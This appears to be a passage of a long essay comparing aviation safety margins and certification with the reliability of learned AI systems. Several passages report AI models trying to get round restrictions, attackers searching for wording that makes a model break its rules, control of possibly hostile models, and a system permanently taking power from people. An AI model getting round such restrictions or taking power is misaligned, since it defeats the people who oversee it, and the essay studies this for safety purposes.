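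Some figures are too coarse for comparing models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions, and gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Mythos 5.1. The true rate could have fallen by 90% or risen tenfold between the two models and stayed below that limit.

The fairest comparisons are between models that took the same tests at about the same time. In these comparisons, behaviour has not steadily improved or worsened. Mythos Preview behaved much better than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. These results count against both the claim that each gain in capability makes a model fail more often and the hope that more capable models will automatically behave better.

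The evidence for rising severity and exposure is stronger, though much of it consists of incidents rather than measurements. To track the failure rate, outsiders would need to run one set of tasks on every new model, keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, and replace any that models learn to recognise. Measuring exposure and severity would still require records of real use, which the companies hold.

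## How aircraft get their safety margins

Aviation has a long public record of use and failure, which outsiders lack for AI models. But regulators have to approve a new aircraft before it has a record of its own, so they require manufacturers to show a safety margin, the measured distance between the worst condition expected in use and the condition at which a system fails. Engineers express this margin as a load for wings and other structures, and as a very low probability of disaster for systems such as flight controls and electrical power.

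### Half as much again

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service. The structure may bend under this load, but not enough to interfere with safe operation, and it must not stay harmfully bent afterwards. The ultimate load is normally 1.5 times the limit load, and the structure must carry it for at least three seconds without breaking.

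Engineers express many of these loads as multiples of the aircraft's weight, written as g. The wings carry 1 g in steady level flight and 2 g in a level turn with 60 degrees of bank. If the limit is 2.5 g, a common figure for airliners, the structure must hold at 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g. The wings of a 200-tonne aircraft would then have to carry 750 tonnes, although the most they are expected to carry in service is 500 tonnes.

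This margin can absorb more than one mistake. Suppose a storm loads a wing to 20% above its limit load, and the wing is 10% weaker than its designers thought. The wing can still carry 1.35 times the limit load, so it survives.

The factor of 1.5 comes as much from history as from physics. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that designers in the 1920s and early 1930s worked directly to a breaking load for three situations: the start of a dive recovery, the end of a pull-up, and inverted flight. They spread the load over the wing without considering aerodynamics, and set no limit on permanent bending. The US Army Air Corps separated limit load from ultimate load in the 1930s. A common explanation for the factor is that the aluminium alloys of the time broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which they began to deform permanently,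 so a wing just strong enough not to stay bent at the limit load would have broken at about 1.5 times that load.

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen point out in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that various spacecraft use a safety factor of 1.4. The *Factor of safety* section for airliners in the Code of Federal Regulations has kept the same wording since 1970.

To test a wing, engineers fix a complete airframe in a rig and bend the wings with hydraulic jacks. When Airbus tested the A380 this way in 2006, the wing broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, roughly 3% short of the requirement, and Airbus had to strengthen it. Manufacturers may rely on calculation instead, but only for types of structure where experience has shown the calculations to be reliable. They must also check their predicted loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that their prediction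 method is reliable.

Once a wing has passed a test at a high load, engineers don't have to test every smaller one, because stress rises steadily with load. A wing that survives a 3.75 g pull-up will also survive one at 3 g. Repeated small loads can still crack the metal over the years, so a separate rule covers fatigue.

### One in a billion

An electrical system has no single load that engineers can raise until it breaks. For systems, they list the ways in which failures could affect the aircraft, called failure conditions, and estimate how likely each one is. The worse the effect, the less likely it must be, as in the risk-analysis rule that Yao borrowed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives these guidelines in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

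| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

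The binding rule, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), is written in words rather than numbers. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Over those 90 million hours, a failure condition with a probability of 10^-9 per hour has about a 9% chance of occurring.

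The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. When British regulators set standards for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that system failures caused a tenth of these, and concluded that such failures should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10^-9 per hour.

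The FAA doesn't treat 10^-9 as a target for accident rates, or as sufficient by itself. If experience suggests that a failure condition can occur, a calculation that puts its probability below 10^-9 won't satisfy the rule. The rule also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is.

Some systems also affect the load on the structure. For example, an aircraft may move its control surfaces automatically to reduce the bending of its wings in gusts. If this system fails, the wings carry more load. The FAA allows a structural factor below 1.5 for the rest of the flight if the aircraft will seldom be in that condition. But if the failure happens more than once in 1,000 hours, the full 1.5 applies.

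### What a second channel is worth

No manufacturer could show that a single pump or computer fails only once in a billion hours. Engineers reach such figures by combining less reliable parts. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control channels, each able to fly it alone and each with a 10^-5 chance of failing in any hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, a tenth of the 10^-9 guideline.

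This depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail at a rate of about 10^-7, a thousand times the rate if they failed independently. A third channel wouldn't help if the shared cause disabled that too. To bring shared failures down to 10^-9, designers would have to ensure that no more than one in 10,000 of each channel's failures was shared.

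In 1989, the disk of a United Airlines DC-10's tail engine burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together in the tail. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. The FAA's list of events that can disable a system and its backup together also includes fires, leaking fluids, lost electrical power, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. Designers guard against these by keeping channels physically apart and giving them separate supplies. Under the FAA's definition, any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent counts as a single failure. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a backup as independent just because nobody has thought of a way for it to fail along with the main system.

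A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. At a typical moment, it has a 0.5% chance of having already failed. If the main channel also fails at 10^-5 per hour, the rate of losing both is 5 × 10^-8 per hour, or 500 times the rate for two channels that the crew can monitor. Checking the backup every 100 hours reduces this to 5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is still too high.

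Under US rules before 2024, the FAA could certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. The FAA now requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they can last. Where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either can stay hidden for more than one flight, the total probability of the hidden failures must be at most one in 1,000.

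### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and they seem to occur at random only because the inputs that expose them arrive unpredictably. Two computers running the same program will produce the same wrong output for the same input, so a second copy gives no protection against a programming error.

By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. One computer running the program nonstop would take about 342,000 years. The world's airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. If each flight lasted two hours and every aircraft ran the same program, the airlines would take about 39 years to reach 3 billion hours. Any change to the program would mean starting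 the test again.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the ways around this problem. It starts with a program that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Another approach is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 corrections. But at ten inputs per second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

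The third approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. This is plausible because different programmers can misunderstand the same difficult part of a problem.

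Testers could easily miss such a weakness in more reliable programs. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a shared error makes both fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times the rate expected if the versions failed independently, yet a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They argued that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is about t/(t + x). After 1,000 hours, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To show that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion, testers would need a billion hours of failure-free running, or strong evidence of some other kind. Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people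 can justify scientifically "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives only one input a month could be tested in 16 days at ten inputs per second, though flight controls need about ten inputs every second in normal use. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in all. He therefore thinks standards are unlikely to require it, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

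### Assurance in place of a measured rate

Regulators deal with this by examining how developers write the software. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead. This means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the code. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It demands more work where a failure would do more harm:

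| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | Requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Many of the objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests. Developers have to show which code implements each requirement and which test checks it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for. At level A, someone other than the author has to check much of this work.

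The strictest kind of test coverage requires testers to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers try the case where both conditions are true, then make each one false in turn while keeping the other true. For a decision that requires ten conditions to be true, 11 tests are enough, although there are 1,024 possible combinations.

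A program that meets every DO-178C objective for level A has no measured probability of failure, and engineers normally leave programming errors out of their 10^-9 calculations. No experiment could establish that DO-178C, or any rival method, produces software this reliable, for the same reason that nobody can test a single program to that level. The case for the standard therefore rests on engineering judgment and on how such software has performed in service. DO-178C is also better at checking whether a program meets its requirements than whether the requirements are safe, a weakness that mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX.

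### How accidents correct the numbers

Calculated margins can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated that a battery in its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries overheated within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. The true rate was probably hundreds of times higher than the estimate. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about three months, until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

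The margin limited the damage here only because people reported the failures and had the power to stop the flights. US rules require manufacturers to notify the FAA within 24 hours of determining that certain serious failures have occurred. After an accident, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the regulator look for causes and recommend changes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. After the 787 fires, it recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind their safety calculations for new technology. The FAA's 2024 guidance does so.

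These corrections can be slow. The same 2024 rule addresses recommendations about rudder controls that the NTSB made in 1999. Investigations also often fall short of international requirements. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as required.

An aircraft's safety margin holds only within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, weights and manoeuvres for which the engineers calculated the loads. The flight manual lists these limits for pilots, and on some aircraft the flight computers block commands that would exceed them.

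Even so, an envelope can leave out something important. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 leaving New York flew into another aircraft's wake, and its pilot pushed the rudder fully from side to side several times. The tail fin broke off at nearly twice its limit load, and 265 people died. The NTSB found that the fin had been stronger than the rules required. Many pilots believed that no control movement could break an aircraft flying as slowly as this one was, but the design rules covered only a single rudder movement, not repeated reversals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* now include a section on rudder reversals.

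### The accident record

Flying has become much safer. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. IATA counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. If flights average two hours, that is about 0.7 per million hours, a sixth of the earlier figure, though the two counts may define accidents differently.

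IATA's figures allow a better comparison over a shorter period. There was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016, and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The figures vary a good deal from year to year because there are so few fatal accidents. In 2025, eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board, compared with seven accidents and 244 deaths the year before.

Aircraft systems also seem to cause fewer severe accidents than the regulators' original calculation allowed. If flights average two hours, the limit of one severe accident in 10 million hours would have allowed system failures to cause almost eight severe accidents in 2025. There were about that many fatal accidents that year from all causes, including collisions and obstacles beside runways.

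But aircraft design explains only part of this record. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines' jets averaged 5.37 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets, although airlines in both regions buy many of the same models. The difference must come largely from the age of the aircraft and from how people maintain, fly and oversee them. Africa also had the lowest share of properly completed accident reports, at 19%, so its airlines and regulators have less to learn from after an accident.

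## Whether learned systems can have margins like those of aircraft

The factor of 1.5 for a wing and the figure of 10^-9 for a catastrophic failure depend on several things that are roughly true of aircraft:

- Engineers can measure the load on a part.
- They know about how bad the load can get.
- They can find the breaking point by testing.
- The part behaves smoothly between the loads they have tested.
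- Most parts fail independently of each other.
- Nobody is searching for the weak spot.
- People can survive most failures, or at least study them and correct the rest of the fleet.

Aircraft don't always meet these conditions. When an engine disk burst on a DC-10, it disabled three hydraulic systems at once, and the rules for the A300's tail fin didn't cover one way a pilot could use the rudder. But these were exceptions, and engineers could correct them. A general-purpose learned system fails to meet most of the conditions in ordinary use.

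### Loads and breaking points

An accelerometer can show how hard a manoeuvre is straining a wing, but no instrument shows how close a request is to making a language model fail. Long, difficult or unfamiliar requests may be riskier than others, but no single number ranks requests from safe to dangerous. Length, for example, does not reliably predict risk, because a two-line question can cause more trouble than a hundred-page contract.

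Guo found that a transformer's accuracy collapses at a certain depth of reasoning, which may be the nearest thing to a breaking load. The lowest such depth among the twelve designs was 19, so a developer who allowed no task deeper than 12 would have a safety factor of almost 1.6. But tasks seldom come labelled with their depth, and this margin would protect only against faulty reasoning. A model can also do harm by reasoning correctly towards something it shouldn't do.

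The worst case is easier to identify for a narrow system such as the letter-sorting machine, whose developers can collect many examples of bad handwriting and torn envelopes. The worst request to a general assistant depends on what millions of users think to ask and which tools the assistant has when they ask.

Developers can make a model fail in tests, but they learn much less from this than Airbus learned from breaking the A380's wing. The wing broke at 1.45 times the limit load, so Airbus knew it would hold at lower loads. When a tester finds a request that makes a model misbehave, milder requests may do the same.

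Smooth behaviour lets a few tests cover all the cases between them. Suppose a program controls a car's brakes, and engineers know that changing the speed by 1 km/h never changes the stopping distance by more than 2 metres. If the car stops with at least a metre to spare at every whole number of km/h, it also stops in time at the speeds in between, because each is within half a km/h of a tested speed. Covering speeds from 0 to 100 km/h takes 101 tests. With ten such inputs instead of one, it would take about 10^20 tests.

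An image gives a network many thousands of inputs, and the network can be much more sensitive to some changes in them than to others. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 58% confidence. The changes were too small for people to see, but the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99% confidence. For some small networks, such as those that help aircraft avoid collisions, a proof can cover the inputs between those tested, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model's general behaviour.

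### Copies share their faults

Engineers make aircraft controls reliable by duplicating them. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture on control engineering, gives the basic rule that a majority vote needs 2f + 1 channels to keep working after f failures. Three channels can survive one failure, and five can survive two. But identical channels share design errors, which Stein calls "generic faults". To guard against these, the Airbus A320 uses two makes of processor and runs software that different teams wrote in different programming languages.

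Copies of one AI model are identical channels. In the comments on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, one commenter suggests that if 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre were aligned, people could treat the rest as unreliable components and build a reliable institution out of the whole. That would work if the failures were independent, as with the three stored copies of a bit, where a majority vote cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to about three in a million. But if three copies of a model are each wrong once in 1,000 requests, and nine-tenths of their errors come from something in the request that misleads every copy, the majority is wrong about 900 times in a million, so voting removes only a tenth of the errors.

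Different models would share fewer faults, but their outputs are harder to compare, because two correct computer programs may not have a single line in common and two wrong answers to a question may be identical. Even on aircraft, channels seldom agree exactly because their sensors read slightly different signals, so designers have to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

### Opponents and survivors

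People search for wording that will get a model to break its rules, whereas the wind isn't aimed at an aircraft's weakest rivet. If one in 10,000 variations of a forbidden request works, an attacker whose software tries 10,000 random variations has a 63% chance of finding one that does.

But searching can give the attacker away. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker has to get past a refusal only once but must avoid detection on every attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of raising at least one. Detection doesn't help when attackers can practise on their own copy of the model, as they can with models whose weights are public.

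Aviation has opponents too, and it relies on passenger screening, guards and locked cockpit doors to stop them, rather than on the 1.5 safety factor. Even these measures can fail against an insider who is supposed to be at the controls. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew a sound aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

The last condition, that people can survive failures and study them, holds for most of what AI systems do today. If the developer has kept the model's weights and a full log, investigators can rerun the model from just before the failure thousands of times and change one word to see what difference it makes, which they can't do after a plane crash. Correcting the fault is harder than in an aircraft. Boeing could redesign the 787's battery without touching the wings, but retraining a model changes many weights at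 once and may alter behaviour that was fine before. Developers also replace their models so often that most users may have moved to a successor before the old one has a long record. The condition would fail if a system permanently took power from people, because they could no longer apply the lessons.

### An aircraft built to be unstable

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. If a gust lifts the nose of an ordinary airliner, the forces on the wings and tail bring it back down, but on the X-29 those forces pushed the nose further up. At some speeds a small tilt doubled about every 0.12 seconds (engineers call this an unstable pole, here at 6 radians per second). The designers accepted this because a stable aircraft usually needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift. Computers had to keep the X-29 level. Stein, whose company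 supplied its control hardware, compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

He uses a result named after the engineer Hendrik Bode to explain what no controller could do for this aircraft. A control system reduces disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies them at others. Its sensitivity, |S(iω)|, is the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so a value below 1 is good. The Bode integral holds for every controller that stabilises the aircraft, provided the controller and the aircraft respond only up to some finite frequency:

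∫ ln |S(iω)| dω = π · (sum of the unstable poles),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies means an equal amount of amplification elsewhere. For the X-29 it was 6π, or about 18.8, so there was always more amplification than reduction. Stein calls the quantity "dirt", because a designer can move it around but can't get rid of it.

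A designer might hope to spread the dirt so thinly over infinitely many frequencies that it did no harm. But real hardware follows commands accurately only up to a certain frequency, which Stein put at 40 radians per second for the X-29. The aircraft needed good control up to about 3. The lowest possible peak in its sensitivity was therefore

e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73,

which Stein gives as about 1.75. Whatever the controller, disturbances at some frequencies would grow by more than 70%.

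This affected the phase margin, which measures how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The US military standard required 45 degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. Stein's best design achieved 35, and the X-29 flew only because it was excused from meeting the standard. By his formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required hardware twice as fast or an aircraft less than half as unstable.

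In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) checked this analysis for NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. In one flight condition the margin was 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second, so an unexpected delay of about 43 milliseconds would have made the aircraft unstable. A margin of 45 degrees would have allowed 55 milliseconds.

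Grauer confirmed that 40 radians per second was an appropriate figure, but found that it depended partly on the control program, which had raised it from about 25. He also noted that a given peak in sensitivity guarantees only a minimum phase margin, and the actual margin can be higher. The total amount of dirt is still fixed mathematically, but the resulting loss of phase margin is less exact than Stein implied in his lecture. Grauer considers Stein's method useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for designing a controller.

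The controller also worked only within limits, because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. If correcting a disturbance requires more than that, an unstable aircraft goes out of control. These limits contributed to the loss of two Saab Gripen fighters, in 1989 and 1993. The X-29 completed 374 flights without an accident.

So a machine can lose a natural restraint and still be safe, which counts against the idea that added freedom must defeat control. But the X-29's engineers could calculate how much safety margin the instability took away, though Stein admits that the design teams noticed the loss only at the last moment because their software had hidden it. Nobody knows a law that would allow a similar calculation for learned systems. A model with fixed weights doesn't necessarily drift away from what people want the way the X-29's nose drifted from level, though errors can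 build up over a long task. If researchers could measure how fast those errors build up and how fast an overseer can correct them, they might be able to do a similar calculation.

### New freedom under an old safety argument

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could act only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the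 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric switches, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later. The system relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to push two aircraft into dives, and 346 people on board died.

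Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "catastrophic". On the FAA's scale, that raises the permitted probability from about 10^-9 to about 10^-5 per flight hour and allows a single failure to cause it. Boeing had tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees in a simulator, but not a movement of 2.5 degrees or repeated activations.

It also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Under the old limit it would have stopped after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing, but under the new one it could keep moving for about nine. The assumption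 was doubtful even before the redesign, because in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing never told the FAA about this test.

The official investigations largely agree that nobody properly reassessed the system. The Indonesian accident report found that the new limit let the stabiliser move much further than the original safety assessment had described (quoted in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expansion to lower speeds. The US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the increased power but key certification engineers did not (reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose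 key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the expanded range many times and that FAA staff had seen it operate in flight tests. This may be true, but knowing about a change is different from redoing the safety analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that weaknesses in that process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

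One weakness of the process was that it covered only changes and whatever they affected. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, and MCAS didn't affect it, so the sensor escaped attention even though it now helped to control the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended also examining anything that affects a change. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. A military tanker already had a more conservative version of MCAS, which used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

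A company that gives a tested language model a new tool is making a similar change. Suppose a model misreads one customer in 10,000 while drafting replies for staff to check, and the company then lets it issue refunds by itself. The same model may misread customers just as rarely, but its errors now cost money and staff no longer catch them. The old test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the argument that the system is safe. The company can avoid this mistake by redoing the argument whenever it adds a tool or removes a check. An aircraft manufacturer can do this by going through a finite list of functions, but a general agent may combine a new tool with its existing ones in ways that nobody has listed.

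### Would ordinary engineering practice be enough?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He thought people worried about extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting these practices. In 2022 he called for a proper specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use. This proposal has considerable merit, because engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by writing down what each must do and checking that it does. AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and the chatbots mostly follow them.

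Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He agrees that AI needs the standards of high-reliability engineering and calls them the bare minimum. But he argues that nobody knows how to apply them to an AI that could, for example, found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. Much of such an AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought to specify.

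One could specify only what the system must not do, such as breaking the law. A commenter under the essay similarly suggests listing the unwanted outcomes and the conditions in which they could occur, an approach based on Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Byrnes answers that a capable system would find loopholes in the letter of any list. If it reliably followed the spirit, he says, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. He overstates this, because even a well-meaning accountant needs to know the tax rules. But a specification can't give a system good intentions, and Byrnes is right that nobody knows how to guarantee them.

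Another commenter replies that engineering could still make narrow tasks very reliable, just as car engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car might work 99.99% of the time on that track and still fail in cold rain at high speed. Engineers need to understand why the car works to predict how it will do in the rain without testing it there.

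Barak uses aviation both as a model and as a warning. He puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights, well below IATA's recent average of one in 5.6 million. He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. That means the rate halved about every seven and a half years. To fall as far in ten years, it would have to halve every 18 months. He says AI is also harder because it has no single outcome to track, such as whether an aircraft landed safely.

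He still favours detailed specifications, and thinks developers should be able to meet them as reliably as the stakes require, perhaps by using more computing power for safety. He concedes that nobody knows how to do this yet. Unlike Byrnes, he doesn't think it requires understanding a model's inner workings, since people already direct companies and large programs that nobody fully understands.

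Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so experience with today's models will carry over. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that keeps learning and works in a world very unlike its tests. Better testing and monitoring could achieve a lot if Barak is right, but if Byrnes is right, a good record could be as misleading as the car's record on the indoor track.

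Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that may be hostile, doubts the comparison for another reason. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test separately, and the main task is to keep their failure rates low. An AI system may consist of one or a few models that nobody understands, connected by fairly simple software. If the danger comes from what the model is trying to do, the problem is more like guarding against a disloyal employee than keeping a pump from failing. The Germanwings crash was a problem of the first kind, because the co-pilot deliberately flew a working aircraft into a mountain.

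In an online exchange, a critic replied that the difference comes from researchers' current ignorance, not from anything permanent about AI. Learning how to keep AI systems from becoming adversaries used to be the main aim of alignment research, and success would make ordinary safety arguments possible. The critic also found the comparison useful because it shows how much more risk people are accepting from AI than from aircraft. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was horrifying by aviation's standards and that in theory a safety argument might not need to treat AI as an adversary.

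Another participant thought that developers could probably bring the risk down to between 1% and 5% even with powerful models they don't understand, as long as the models weren't arbitrarily powerful. At IATA's recent fatal accident rate, about 56,000 flights together carry a 1% chance of at least one fatal accident, and a plane crash doesn't endanger everyone on Earth. Shlegeris describes today's systems better, but the critic is right that this doesn't establish a permanent limit.

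### What aviation regulators allow

Regulators have begun to write rules for a small part of machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. DO-178C expects developers to trace lines of code to written requirements, but nobody can do this for each weight in a network, so EASA looks at the data and the training instead. Developers have to define the operating domain and show that their data represent it.

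In November 2025 EASA proposed its first regulation based on this guidance. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, for later, along with generative and hybrid systems. The proposal therefore excludes the large language models at the centre of the wider debate, which are generative and usually trained partly with rewards. It also excludes more independent automation, which EASA calls Level 3. EASA doesn't consider artificial general intelligence certifiable at present.

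EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI sets out a general framework, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards these specific requirements in September 2026. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists advanced automation and a wider range of AI techniques as work for 2024 to 2027.

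The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also proceeds in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Engineers can assess a fixed system before it flies, but one that keeps learning could change after approval, so someone would have to keep assessing it in use. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies are also working together on flight-deck automation and routes to certification, with regular reviews by their leaders.

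## Making a learned system safer by limiting what it can do

European regulators' first rules for AI in aviation leave out the learned systems with the most freedom. People could take a similar approach elsewhere and limit what a system can do, if that is where the risk comes from. How much safer this makes the system depends on whether anyone can state the limit precisely and enforce it. The drawback is that the system can't do useful work that falls outside the limit.

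### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

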